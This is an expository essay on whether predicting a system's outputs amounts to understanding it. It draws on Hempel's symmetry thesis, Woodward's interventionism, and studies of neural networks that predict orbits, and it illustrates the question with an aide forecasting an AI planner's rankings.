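# Does predicting a system's outputs amount to understanding it?

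## What does it mean to understand a system, and what does it mean to predict it?

Predicting a system means saying correctly what it will do. Understanding it means, roughly, knowing why it does that and how its behaviour would differ if something about it or its surroundings were different. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science wrote far more about prediction and explanation than about understanding, a word many of them thought too psychological to be useful. Since about 2000, both they and epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) have studied understanding as a subject in its own right. They disagree about whether a person who predicts a system well enough thereby understands it.

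Suppose a brigade commander has to get a force across a river. An AI system has generated several dozen plans, filtered out all but three, and ranked those three on a screen. The commander's aide has sat through two hundred exercises with the system and predicts, before the screen loads, that the plan with the shortest approach march will be ranked first. The aide is almost always right.

This is a real skill, and it can fairly be called *output prediction*, which means saying correctly what a system will produce for a given input. But the aide can't say much about why short marches rank highest. The software may penalise fuel use, or it may penalise hours spent under enemy drones, which a short march reduces. Or perhaps the shortest road in all two hundred exercises also happened to be the one with tree cover, and length has nothing to do with the ranking. Each explanation fits the aide's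 record equally well, but they imply different rankings when fuel is plentiful, when low cloud grounds the drones, or when the short road runs over open fields. The aide cannot tell which of those changes would alter the ranking, and knows nothing about the plans that never reached the screen.

Philosophers distinguish knowledge, which the aide has, from understanding, which the aide is missing. The aide knows *that* plan B will come first. This kind of knowledge can be easy to acquire, and a person can have it without knowing related facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of people who open their eyes and know that it is raining, but may have no idea why or when it will stop. Adding more such knowledge does not obviously produce understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* includes the stock case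 of a student who has memorized a textbook's facts but seems to understand next to nothing.

*Understanding-why* is understanding why a particular thing happened, not just knowing that it did. Most writers think it requires a true explanation. Duncan Pritchard's example is a house that burned down because of faulty wiring. An owner who blames an arsonist does not understand why it burned down, even if the arson story is coherent. So if the aide accepts the fuel story, but the software actually scores exposure to drones, the aide may predict correctly for months and still not understand why plan B won.

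Philosophers call the understanding of a whole subject or system *objectual understanding*. Jonathan Kvanvig's examples are understanding the presidency and understanding politics. Stephen Grimm suggests that people in such cases understand something like a structure whose parts depend on one another. A *dependence relation* is any relation in which one thing is as it is because of another, and causation is the main example. Many philosophers add that a person must *grasp* these relations, which is supposed to take more than believing that they exist. A person can have objectual understanding despite some errors, since otherwise an expert would lose it by holding a single false belief about a minor point.

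A person can understand why a system produced a particular output while understanding very little about the system itself. If an engineer tells the aide that plan B came first today because the northern bridge is down, and the aide follows this, the aide understands the reason for that one ranking but is still far from understanding the system.

### The feeling of understanding

Understanding often comes with a feeling that something has fallen into place, and for decades that feeling made philosophers suspicious of the topic. Carl Hempel, who helped make explanation a respectable subject in the philosophy of science, was reluctant to tie it to understanding because he worried that bad explanations can satisfy people. They may clear up someone's puzzlement and "give the questioner a sense of having attained some understanding" without offering anything that can be objectively tested. Conspiracy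 theories often do this. Friedman (1974) quotes Hempel's view that words such as "comprehensible" "do not belong to the vocabulary of logic".

Friedman replied that a psychological ingredient does not make a thing merely subjective. Knowledge has one too, since knowing something requires believing it, yet few conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. In 2004 Henk de Regt distinguished more sharply between the feeling of understanding and understanding itself, and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. He also accused J. D. Trout, who had written on the sense of understanding in 2002, of dismissing understanding as irrelevant to knowledge. Trout answered in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005, online 2022) that de Regt had missed Trout's distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding. De Regt's *The epistemic value of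 understanding* (2009) challenges the "objectivist" view of Hempel and Trout and argues that science cannot reach its aims without the pragmatic side of explanation, in particular theories that scientists find intelligible. The two seem to agree that the feeling of understanding can mislead, but they disagree about what role understanding plays in science.

People can feel that they understand something much better than they do. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) describes experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in which participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they knew the workings of various devices and systems. They rated their original knowledge again after explaining those workings in detail, after answering questions that experts consider central to understanding the device, and after reading a short expert explanation. The ratings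 dropped strongly, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories fairly well, so the illusion seems to apply mainly to knowing how things work.

Two of Keil's suggestions fit the aide. One is that people confuse what they carry in their heads with what they can read off the object in front of them, and the aide has spent two hundred exercises in front of a screen. The other is that people take the feeling of understanding as a signal that they know enough and can stop asking questions. A long run of correct predictions could easily trigger that feeling. As far as the sources show, nobody has run the experiment on military staff, and Ylikoski gives reasons for extending the finding to working scientists but offers this only as a hypothesis. Still, the aide's confidence is poor evidence of understanding. What the aide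 can do would be better evidence, and Ylikoski thinks understanding is itself an ability that depends on knowledge of dependence relations.

### The system, the plan and the situation

When someone at the briefing says "I understand it", "it" could mean at least three things: the AI system, the plan the system proposes, or the situation the plan is about (the river, the weather and the enemy). People switch between these meanings without noticing.

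The programmer who wrote the ranking code may understand the system well. They know how the score combines march length, fuel and expected losses, and how the ranking would change if the weight on fuel doubled. But they may see plan B as little more than a list of timings, and the valley as a set of coordinates.

An instructor at a staff college who reads plan B on paper can see that the bridging has to finish before dawn, because the smoke screen will not outlast the morning wind, and that the reserve waits on the near bank in case the bridging is late. Understanding the plan in this way does not require knowing the software, or knowing whether the far bank is firm enough for vehicles. A scout who has spent a month in the valley could say whether the bank is firm enough, and could explain why the meadows flood every afternoon and why the enemy gave up the eastern ford, without having seen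 the plan or heard of the software.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to John Greco. When a driver looks at the fuel gauge and forms a belief about the fuel, the fuel is the object and the gauge is the vehicle. Few drivers could say how the gauge works. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a corresponding distinction for machine learning, between "phenomenon understanding" and "model understanding". In that paper, model understanding covers a model's learned representations, decision boundaries and input-output mappings. The aide knows part of the mapping, and so would presumably have a little model understanding already. Some of the disagreement over whether predictors understand is probably about how to use the word "understand".

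Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a good explanation of an accurate model would not by itself explain the phenomenon being modeled. Let *f* be the way a natural phenomenon turns inputs into outcomes, *h* a model trained to approximate *f*, and *g* an explanation of the model. A scientist checks that the model is reliable by comparing the outputs of *h* with the outcomes of *f*, and that the explanation is faithful by comparing *g* with *h*. Neither comparison tests how *f* produces its outcomes, so even a perfect score on both would not show that the phenomenon works the way the model does. To show that, the scientist needs something more, such as independent theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

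Oh and Jin write about scientific models. A system that ranks plans differs because there may be no single correct ranking in the world for it to match, but the main point still seems to apply. An accurate account of why the software put plan B first is information about the software. That account may include firm ground on the far bank as a reason, but it would be the same if the bank had collapsed last night and nobody had updated the map.

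### Sufficient, necessary, and how much

Whether prediction amounts to understanding is two questions. The first is whether prediction is *sufficient* for understanding, so that anyone who predicts a system's outputs well enough understands it. The second is whether prediction is *necessary* for understanding, so that anyone who understands the system must be able to predict its outputs. A person could consistently answer yes to either question and no to the other.

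The aide seems to be a weak counterexample to the claim that prediction is sufficient for understanding. The aide predicts only one feature of the output, and only in *familiar cases*, where the inputs are like those already observed. Somebody who thinks prediction is sufficient can reply that the aide is just a mediocre predictor, and that a better one would also be right in *changed cases*, where the usual pattern among the factors no longer holds. The strength of this reply depends on how much we require of "prediction". *From Observation to Insight* (2026) distinguishes describing how a phenomenon unfolds within an observed regime from explaining why it must unfold that way, and the aide plainly only describes. Ylikoski gives predictors more credit. On Ylikoski's view, people can show that they understand a thing by anticipating what it will do, including what it would do in circumstances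 that never arise, and the wider the range the better, other things being equal. But Ylikoski does not equate understanding with the ability to predict, because people also show understanding by controlling or repairing a thing and, in science, by explaining it.

The literature is also split on whether understanding requires prediction. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes that understanding "goes beyond mere capacity to predict", but still includes prediction in the definition. On this definition, whoever understands a property of a target has an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, and can derive predictions from that model without relying on luck or rote memory. Hubert and Malfatti, in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, propose five conditions for understanding a phenomenon to the highest conceivable extent, including truth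 and intelligibility. They argue that making novel predictions is not a reasonable addition to the list.

If the ranking code in the river case settled ties with a random draw, the programmer would understand exactly why ties were settled that way but couldn't say which of two tied plans would come first. The programmer then seems to understand the system without being able to predict its output. Someone who thinks understanding requires prediction will point out that the programmer can still predict that each plan will win about half the time. Both descriptions are correct, and the disagreement is over whether understanding requires predicting each output or only how often each one occurs.

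Nearly everyone in this literature accepts that understanding comes in degrees. Ylikoski's example is a personal computer. Some people know a piece of software well, others know the hardware, and most just use the machine, yet all of them understand something about it. Freeborn's example is the motion of the planets. Tycho Brahe had excellent records of where Mars had been and could interpolate to where it would be next. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and Newton derived the ellipse from an inverse-square law of force. Freeborn holds that even Brahe had some very limited understanding, that Kepler had more, and that Newton had more still.

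Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, has turned this into a formal logic. A formula U with a person *i* and a number *n* attached means that *i* meets the *n*th standard for understanding why some statement φ is true. Anyone who meets a higher standard meets all the lower ones, and ideal understanding means meeting every finite one. The step from the first level to the second is easiest to see in the earlier logics on which Wei builds:

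- Minimal understanding, or knowing why: ∃t Kᵢ(t : φ). There is an explanation *t* such that *i* knows that *t* explains φ.
- Ordinary understanding-why: ∃t₁∃t₂ Kᵢ(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)). The person also knows a further explanation, *t₂*, of why *t₁* explains φ.

Bradford Skow uses litmus paper to distinguish knowing why something happened from understanding why. Someone can know why the paper turned red (it was put in acid) without knowing how acid turns it red. Skow says this person does not understand why it turned red. Grimm objects that such a strict rule would exclude most everyday understanding, since people chopping onions surely understand why their eyes are watering, though few know the mechanism. Others, including Paulina Sliwa, say people in such cases have some understanding, but not much. If understanding can come in degrees, this third answer seems the most sensible, and the remaining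 dispute is over how much someone must grasp to count as understanding.

Wei does not say where the threshold for understanding lies, and the logic does not specify what makes one standard more demanding than another. Wei's opening example suggests that the standard depends on the setting. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around may count as understanding in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar. Comparisons between people are also relative to one statement at a time. The aide may understand better than the commander why plan B came first, while the commander understands better why the enemy is holding the ridge. It would be a mistake to combine these comparisons to decide which of the two "understands more".

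For the same reason, evidence of some understanding does not establish enough understanding for a particular purpose. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a short program that prints the song about ninety-nine bottles. A beginner with a shallow understanding of the code can make the song start at seventy-seven, but fixing the line that comes out as "1 bottles" takes a deeper understanding. The shallow understanding is enough for someone who only wants a shorter song. Likewise, the aide knows enough to have the right map sheets on the table before the briefing begins, but not enough to tell the commander whether plan B would still come first if the drones were gone.

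## Why did philosophers of science separate explanation from prediction?

In the mid-twentieth century, the leading theory of explanation held that explaining an event and predicting it take the same reasoning and differ only in whether the event has happened yet. Over the next two decades, philosophers found many cases that the theory seemed to get wrong, and several of these are still the standard examples.

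*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) starts with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly, then rises quickly. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside the tube. Then the mercury heats up and rises because it expands much more than glass.

Some of the statements in this explanation describe conditions: the tube is glass, mercury partly fills it, and it is in hot water. The others are general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they logically entail that the mercury will drop and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim gave the explanation of an event this form:

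- Conditions: C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ
- Laws: L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ
- Therefore: E, a description of the event

Philosophers call this the *deductive-nomological model*, from *nomos*, the Greek word for law. It requires that E follow logically from the conditions and laws, that the derivation need at least one law, that the premises be testable by experiment or observation, and that they be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises, but then an explanation could be correct until new evidence came in and incorrect afterward. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

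The derivation has the same logic whether we work through it before or after the event. We are explaining if we know that the mercury dropped and then look for the laws and conditions, and predicting if we start with the laws and conditions and derive the drop before it happens. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. By their test, it is incomplete to say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

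This idea became known as the *symmetry thesis*. Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, describes why it appealed to the logical positivists, a movement that wanted to keep untestable metaphysics out of science. Many of them suspected that talk of explanation was metaphysics of just this kind. If explanations were only predictions that arrived late, there was nothing to fear from them. Hempel later split the thesis into two claims:

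- Every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction.
- Every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation.

The second claim bears on the aide, who predicts rankings well. If it were true, a good enough prediction that plan B comes first would also explain why it does.

### Prediction without explanation

Suppose that whenever a barometer falls sharply, a storm follows. The barometer fell sharply this morning, so there will be a storm. This argument has the form of a deductive-nomological explanation, and it is a reasonable way to predict the storm. But the barometer's fall does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A defender of the model could object that the generalisation isn't a real law, since barometers break. But we could restrict it to working barometers, and the reading would still not explain the storm.

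The flagpole example, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, is harder to dismiss because nobody doubts the law it uses, that light travels in straight lines. When the sun is at angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* = *h* / tan θ. With the sun at 30 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. The height of the pole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the shadow. But we can also rearrange the equation to *h* = *s* tan θ and deduce the height from the shadow. This deduction is just as valid and its premises are just as true, yet the pole is ten metres high because somebody ordered it at that height, not because of its shadow.

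Douglas uses "prediction" for any claim about something the predictor does not yet know, whether or not it lies in the future. In that sense, we can predict the pole's height from its shadow before measuring it, even though the pole is already standing.

Wesley Salmon, one of the main writers on explanation after Hempel, gave the third case. A man regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills. No man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, so this man will not become pregnant. The prediction is very safe, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't become pregnant.

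All three cases count against the claim that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation, but the predictions fail to explain for different reasons. The storm and the barometer reading share a cause, the shadow depends on the pole and not the other way round, and the man's failure to become pregnant doesn't depend on the pills at all. Logical deduction doesn't capture these differences, because it requires only that the conclusion follow from the premises, and a conclusion can follow from facts that did nothing to bring it about.

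Hempel defended this half of the thesis only weakly, calling it open to question and offering possible counterexamples. For instance, a set of measurements may strongly support the belief that a metal's electrical resistance rises with its temperature without explaining why it does. He thought this was because such predictions do not rely on laws, whereas explanations must. That is true of the measurements but not of the flagpole, where the prediction relies on the same law as the explanation.

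### Explanation without prediction

Hempel defended the claim that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction. He thought that any acceptable answer to "Why did this happen?" must give us grounds for expecting the event, at least with reasonable probability.

Michael Scriven argued that we can sometimes explain an event we couldn't have predicted. His example was paresis, a disease of the brain that only people with syphilis develop. If a patient has paresis, we can explain it by saying they had syphilis. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who knew about the infection should have predicted that this patient would not get it.

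Hempel answered that the infection alone doesn't explain the paresis, because paresis rarely follows it. Only people with tickets can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why a man won first prize.

Which of them is right seems to depend on which question we ask. Syphilis explains why this patient has paresis when a healthy neighbour does not, but it doesn't explain why this patient has it when most people with syphilis do not. Similarly, the lottery ticket explains why the man won and his brother, who never bought one, didn't. So Scriven has found a real explanation that could not have served as a prediction, although it answers a narrower question than a doctor would like.

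Scriven's other case was evolutionary biology, whose proper task he thought was to explain rather than predict. Stephen Toulmin made a similar point. No scientist has used Darwin's theory to predict a new species, he argued, yet competent scientists think it explains a great deal. Hempel replied that people confuse the story of evolution, which describes events such as the appearance and extinction of the dinosaurs, with the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story doesn't explain those events. The theory explains some things but, in his view, not why dinosaurs with their particular features came into existence. He therefore thought the critics overstated both how much the theory explains and its failure to predict.

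Douglas instead answers that evolutionary theory makes many predictions. Palaeontologists can use it to predict which kinds of fossil they will find in rocks of a given age (human bones should not appear beside a tyrannosaur's), and geneticists can use it to predict roughly how similar the genes of two species should be. This seems right, but it does not save the symmetry thesis. The thesis requires that an explanation of the dinosaurs' extinction could have predicted that extinction, whereas these predictions are about fossils and genes.

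Chaotic systems raise a further difficulty, because a person can know the exact rule and still be unable to predict the outcome. One simple rule starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats. If two people apply this rule to starting numbers that differ by one billionth, the gap between their results roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about thirty steps the results are unrelated. Anyone who has to measure the starting number knows it only approximately, and so cannot predict the fortieth number.

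Strictly speaking, this does not refute the symmetry thesis, which says that an explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had had it in time. A person who knew the starting number exactly could have worked out the fortieth, and a person without it cannot derive the fortieth either beforehand or afterwards. Chaos does count against the idea that understanding a system requires foreseeing its particular states. A person who knows this rule, and knows why small errors grow, understands the system very well, including why long forecasts of it fail.

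Radioactive decay is a bigger problem for the thesis. A carbon-14 atom has an even chance of decaying within about 5,730 years, and on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing about the atom determines when it will decay. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in 1959 that quantum mechanics explains single events well but does not let anyone predict them.

Hempel and Oppenheim had set statistical laws aside in 1948. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, made the first attempt at a theory of explanations that use them, in which the premises make the event probable without entailing it. This theory works for events that were highly probable, but not for an atom that decays in the first minute of an experiment when it was very unlikely to. One could insist that such an event has no explanation. Some philosophers go further and restrict explanation to deduction.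 Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, calls this position untenable because physics strongly suggests that the universe is not deterministic.

Language models usually involve chance too. The network computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the network gives "bridge" 70 percent, "ford" 20 percent and "ferry" 10 percent. Someone with the whole network and enough time could calculate these figures exactly, but their best guess, "bridge", would still be wrong 30 percent of the time.

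Longer answers are much less predictable. If each of a hundred tokens had a 70 percent chance of following the ones before it, the chance of getting that exact passage would be about three in ten quadrillion. By Hempel's standard, nobody could explain why the model produced that passage, because nothing made it likely. As with the ranking code that settled ties by a random draw, a person can predict and explain only the distribution of outputs over many runs. In practice, the model's draws come from a program that imitates randomness, so an engineer who knew the program's settings could often reproduce a particular output, but hardly any user knows them.

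### Babylonian tables and brain models

By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis. Toulmin's *Foresight and Understanding* (1961) had made the argument from the history of science rather than from logic. Babylonian astronomers found arithmetical patterns in centuries of their own records of the sky, and used them to forecast when the new moon would appear and when a lunar eclipse was possible. They had no theory of what the moon was or how it moved, and they could not explain why their method worked for eclipses but not for earthquakes or plagues of locusts.

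The Greek thinkers of Ionia, on the coast of what is now Turkey, offered explanations but had little ability to forecast. Anaximander thought that the sun and moon were openings in great hoops of fire, and that an eclipse happened when an opening closed. This was an attempt to explain eclipses, but nobody could have used it to predict the next one. Toulmin thought the Babylonians could forecast without understanding, and that the Ionians were attempting something different that deserves to be called science at least as much.

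The Babylonian half of the contrast is convincing, but the Ionian half is weaker as an example of understanding without prediction, because Anaximander was wrong about the hoops. He was asking the right sort of question, but if understanding why something happened requires a true explanation, he did not understand eclipses.

Modern neuroscience offers a closer comparison, since the same scientists have used both kinds of model on the same problem. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, looks at devices that let a person move a cursor or a robotic arm through electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. A program called a decoder infers the intended movement from the firing of the neurons.

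For nearly three decades researchers used a very simple decoder. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires less as the intended movement turns away from it, following a cosine curve. The decoder predicts the movement by adding up the preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire faster. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires hard and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, anyone can see without doing the sum that the arm will go down and slightly to the left.

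More recent decoders are neural networks that learn the link between firing and movement from recordings. One beat the best of the older methods on speed and accuracy. But its builders can't say in general terms how the speed of an intended movement relates to the firing rate, so they have to run the network to find out.

Chirimuuta finds the same trend in research on vision. Older models treated a cell in the retina as adding up the light in one region and subtracting the light around it. They predicted responses to dots and bars of light well, but responses to photographs badly. Neural networks do much better. One that was trained only on cells' responses to random flicker, like the static on an old television, predicted fairly well how the cells would respond to films of natural scenes. This shows that an opaque predictor can keep working after a large change in its inputs. The network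 still gave its builders little insight into what the cells were doing.

To decide whether a model gives understanding, Chirimuuta uses a test from de Regt. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. The old decoder passes this test, but the network does not. Chirimuuta argues that this trade-off between prediction and intelligibility is real and will remain even with better tools for examining networks. The networks predict well because they approximate the very complicated function that the neurons compute, and a function that complicated will always be harder to think with than a weighted sum. The argument applies only to models of what neurons compute.

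An awkward consequence is that the models that provide understanding are the false ones. The old decoder assumes that motor neurons follow the cosine curve exactly and that their preferred directions are evenly spread, and neither assumption is true. Chirimuuta accepts this and concludes that understanding need not consist in knowing true explanations. A critic could reply that the researchers understood their decoder very well and the motor cortex only roughly.

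### A model that predicted orbits

In these cases nobody fully knows the right answer, so it is hard to say what a model has missed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) chose planetary motion, where the answer is known. They asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's mechanics.

They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next position in each. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems outside the training data, and accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about six thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

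Vafa and colleagues tested the network for Newtonian mechanics by looking at how it learned new tasks. In Newton's theory, what a planet does next depends on its *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made a hundred small datasets, each labelling orbits with some simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network sorted orbits by their Newtonian state, its outputs should have been similar for orbits in similar states. Often they were not, and orbits in very different states received similar outputs.

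Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to output the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the true force at one percent of the points along the orbits in our solar system. It predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. In a larger version of the test, they ran the network's force predictions through a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. When they instead gave the true state to a simple prediction method, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

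The network seems to have relied on a patchwork of rules that were good enough for predicting positions. Networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on the board game Othello also kept little beyond what the prediction task required. They nearly always chose legal moves but made mistakes when reconstructing the board, and the mistaken board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

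Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025. They gave the models a planet's path and ten of its 450 force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, but AI models have improved so much since then that these results are weak evidence about current ones.

A later experiment shows that the result for the orbit network depended on how it was built. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that Vafa and colleagues had cut each axis of space into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the actual coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating. Then they varied how many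 past positions a network could use.

With a hundred past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the gravitational force less well. In effect it fitted a curve to the past and continued it, much as Kepler would have. With only two past positions it was the other way round, and the force was there almost perfectly. A little arithmetic suggests why. If **r**ₙ is the planet's position at step *n*, Δ*t* is the time between steps and **a**ₙ is the planet's acceleration, then for short steps

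**r**ₙ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₙ − **r**ₙ₋₁ + **a**ₙ(Δ*t*)²

The two known positions give the first two terms, and what remains is the acceleration, which the gravitational force determines.

The Keplerian network's forecasts over many steps were more accurate, because a curve fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Anyone choosing a network by its forecasting record would therefore have picked the one that tracked the force less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model of how the world works. They speculate that only the Newtonian network would work in a situation quite unlike its training data.

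### What explanations are good for

Hempel gave his own example of a person who predicts without understanding why. In a dialogue by Galileo, one of the speakers has heard from gunners that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. He says that understanding why this happens is worth far more than the bare information. Galileo derives the 45-degree result from his laws of motion. In modern notation, if we ignore air resistance, a shot fired at speed *v* and angle θ lands at a distance of (*v*²/*g*) sin 2θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This distance is greatest when θ is 45 degrees. The formula also implies that two shots land at the same distance if their angles are equally far above and below 45 degrees, such as 40 and 50 degrees. Galileo thought that perhaps nobody had observed this.

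Evangelista Torricelli's explanation of the lift pump worked in a similar way. Such a pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet, and Torricelli explained that the weight of the air pushes the water up and can support only that much. Mercury is about fourteen times as heavy as water, so the air should support less than two and a half feet of it, and it does. A column of mercury should also be shorter on top of a mountain, where there is less air above it. A few years later, Pascal's brother-in-law carried one up the Puy de Dôme and found that it was.

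Hempel used these cases to show how close explanation is to prediction. They support a looser connection than the symmetry thesis claims, because the interesting predictions are about facts other than the one Galileo or Torricelli set out to explain. Douglas holds a similar view, agreeing that the critics were right about the symmetry thesis, but thinks that philosophers then went too far and stopped discussing prediction in connection with explanation at all. Even Hempel, when he reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, left out a paragraph saying that predictive force gives explanation its importance.

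On Douglas's account, an explanation is a tool for thinking of new predictions. It need not have been able to predict the event it explains, and the new predictions need not be deduced from it. A biologist may work out what a mechanism should do in a slightly different setting, or a physicist may notice that a law ought to hold for meteorites as well as planets. Testing these predictions then shows whether the explanation is any good. Kipling's story of how the elephant got its trunk is a causal explanation of a sort, but Douglas thinks it isn't a scientific one because it gives no clear idea of what else to expect.

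Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, review the reasons for testing an explanation with new predictions even when it already fits everything known. One reason comes from fitting curves to data. It is nearly always possible to find a complicated curve that passes through every point on a graph. Because real measurements contain errors, such a curve follows the errors along with the pattern, and it fits the next batch of points badly. A correct prediction of new data is therefore evidence that the curve was not overfitted. Some philosophers reply that statistical methods can check for overfitting directly, and that a new prediction adds nothing once a curve has passed these checks. Douglas and Magnus accept this for simple curves but think that new predictions have other uses in testing a whole theory.

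The same worry applies to explanations at a briefing. After plan B appears at the top of the screen, a clever officer can always find a reason why it belongs there. If the officer says that plan B won because the northern bridge is down, this suggests that the ranking may change when engineers repair the bridge, which can be checked.

One half of the symmetry thesis fails, because people can predict very well without an explanation. A weaker version of the other half still holds. A good explanation should lead us to expect something we have not yet observed, even if this is only a set of probabilities and even if nobody could have foreseen the event itself. But Douglas's account doesn't show why the weather isn't explained by a barometer reading, which gives us a new, testable prediction every morning. To show that, we need to know which predictions count. James Woodward handles the barometer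 and flagpole cases by asking what would happen if somebody intervened, for example by moving the barometer's needle.

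## What does a what-if question test that ordinary prediction does not?

Moving a barometer's needle neither causes nor prevents a storm, so the reading does not explain the storm, however well it predicts one, as Woodward argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997). On this account, explaining an outcome means showing how it would change if the conditions it depends on were changed. An explanation therefore lets us answer *what-if questions*, which ask how an outcome would have differed if a named factor had been different.

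Woodward's main example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. A physicist divides the wire into tiny segments, uses Coulomb's law to work out what each segment contributes to the field, and adds up the contributions. The result is

*E* = λ / (2πε₀*r*)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, *r* is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Hempel would have accepted this as an explanation because it is a deduction from a law. Woodward thinks it explains the field for a different reason. From the formula we can see that doubling the charge would double the field, and that doubling the distance would halve it. The physicist can also use the same method to find out what the field would be if somebody bent the wire into a loop or replaced it with a charged sphere. Outside a sphere with total charge *Q*, the field is *Q*/(4πε₀*r*²), so doubling the distance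 from the centre would cut it to a quarter. And the physicist learns what the field does not depend on, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

What-if questions also give the right result for the flagpole. Cutting two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but when the shadow shortens because the sun climbs, the pole stays ten metres high. The man who takes his wife's birth-control pills would not become pregnant even if he stopped taking them, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that the pills are irrelevant to his not becoming pregnant.

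### What counts as an intervention

Not every way of lowering a barometer reading is a fair test of whether the reading causes storms. A fall in air pressure lowers the reading, but it also brings the storm. Woodward therefore uses *intervention* in a strict sense. Suppose that we change one factor, *X*, to see whether it affects another, *Y*. The change counts as an intervention if it meets three conditions:

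- It gives *X* a value that *X* would not otherwise have had, and nothing else is responsible for the new value.
- It affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*.
- It has no correlation with the other causes of *Y*.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. If a nervous sailor pushes the needle down only when black clouds gather, storms will regularly follow, but the clouds account for this. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by letting chance decide when to push. Hitchcock and Woodward say that controlled experiments are designed to get as close as possible to an ideal intervention.

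An intervention does not have to involve a person. A lightning strike that knocked the needle down would count, provided it had no other effect on the weather. Woodward admits that the definition uses causal language, so it could not explain causation to someone who lacked the idea. But applying it requires knowing how the change in *X* came about and what else affects *Y*, not already knowing whether *X* causes *Y*.

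A generalisation used in an explanation also has to keep holding when we intervene, which Woodward calls *invariance*. Suppose all the coins in Woodward's pocket are dimes. This stays true when the weather changes, but putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime. The generalisation correctly describes every coin already in the pocket, but we can't use it to predict what would happen to a coin we added.

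Invariance comes in degrees. Under Hooke's law, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far we stretch it, *F* = −*kX*, but this holds only until we stretch the spring so far that it breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range, though not where the effects of general relativity matter. Both can explain things within their range, so on Woodward's view an explanation does not need the true law of nature that Hempel required.

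### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, uses them to argue that people who ask for explanations of AI systems are really asking causal questions. Applied to the barometer, the levels are:

- *Association*: how likely is a storm on a day when we see that the barometer reads low?
- *Intervention*: how likely is a storm if somebody sets the barometer to low?
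- *Counterfactual*: the barometer fell this morning and a storm came. Would it have come if somebody had held the needle up?

In symbols, the first level concerns P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* given that we observe *X*. The second concerns P(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* given that somebody makes *X* happen. The "do" means that we cut *X* off from its usual causes, as holding the needle cuts it off from the air pressure.

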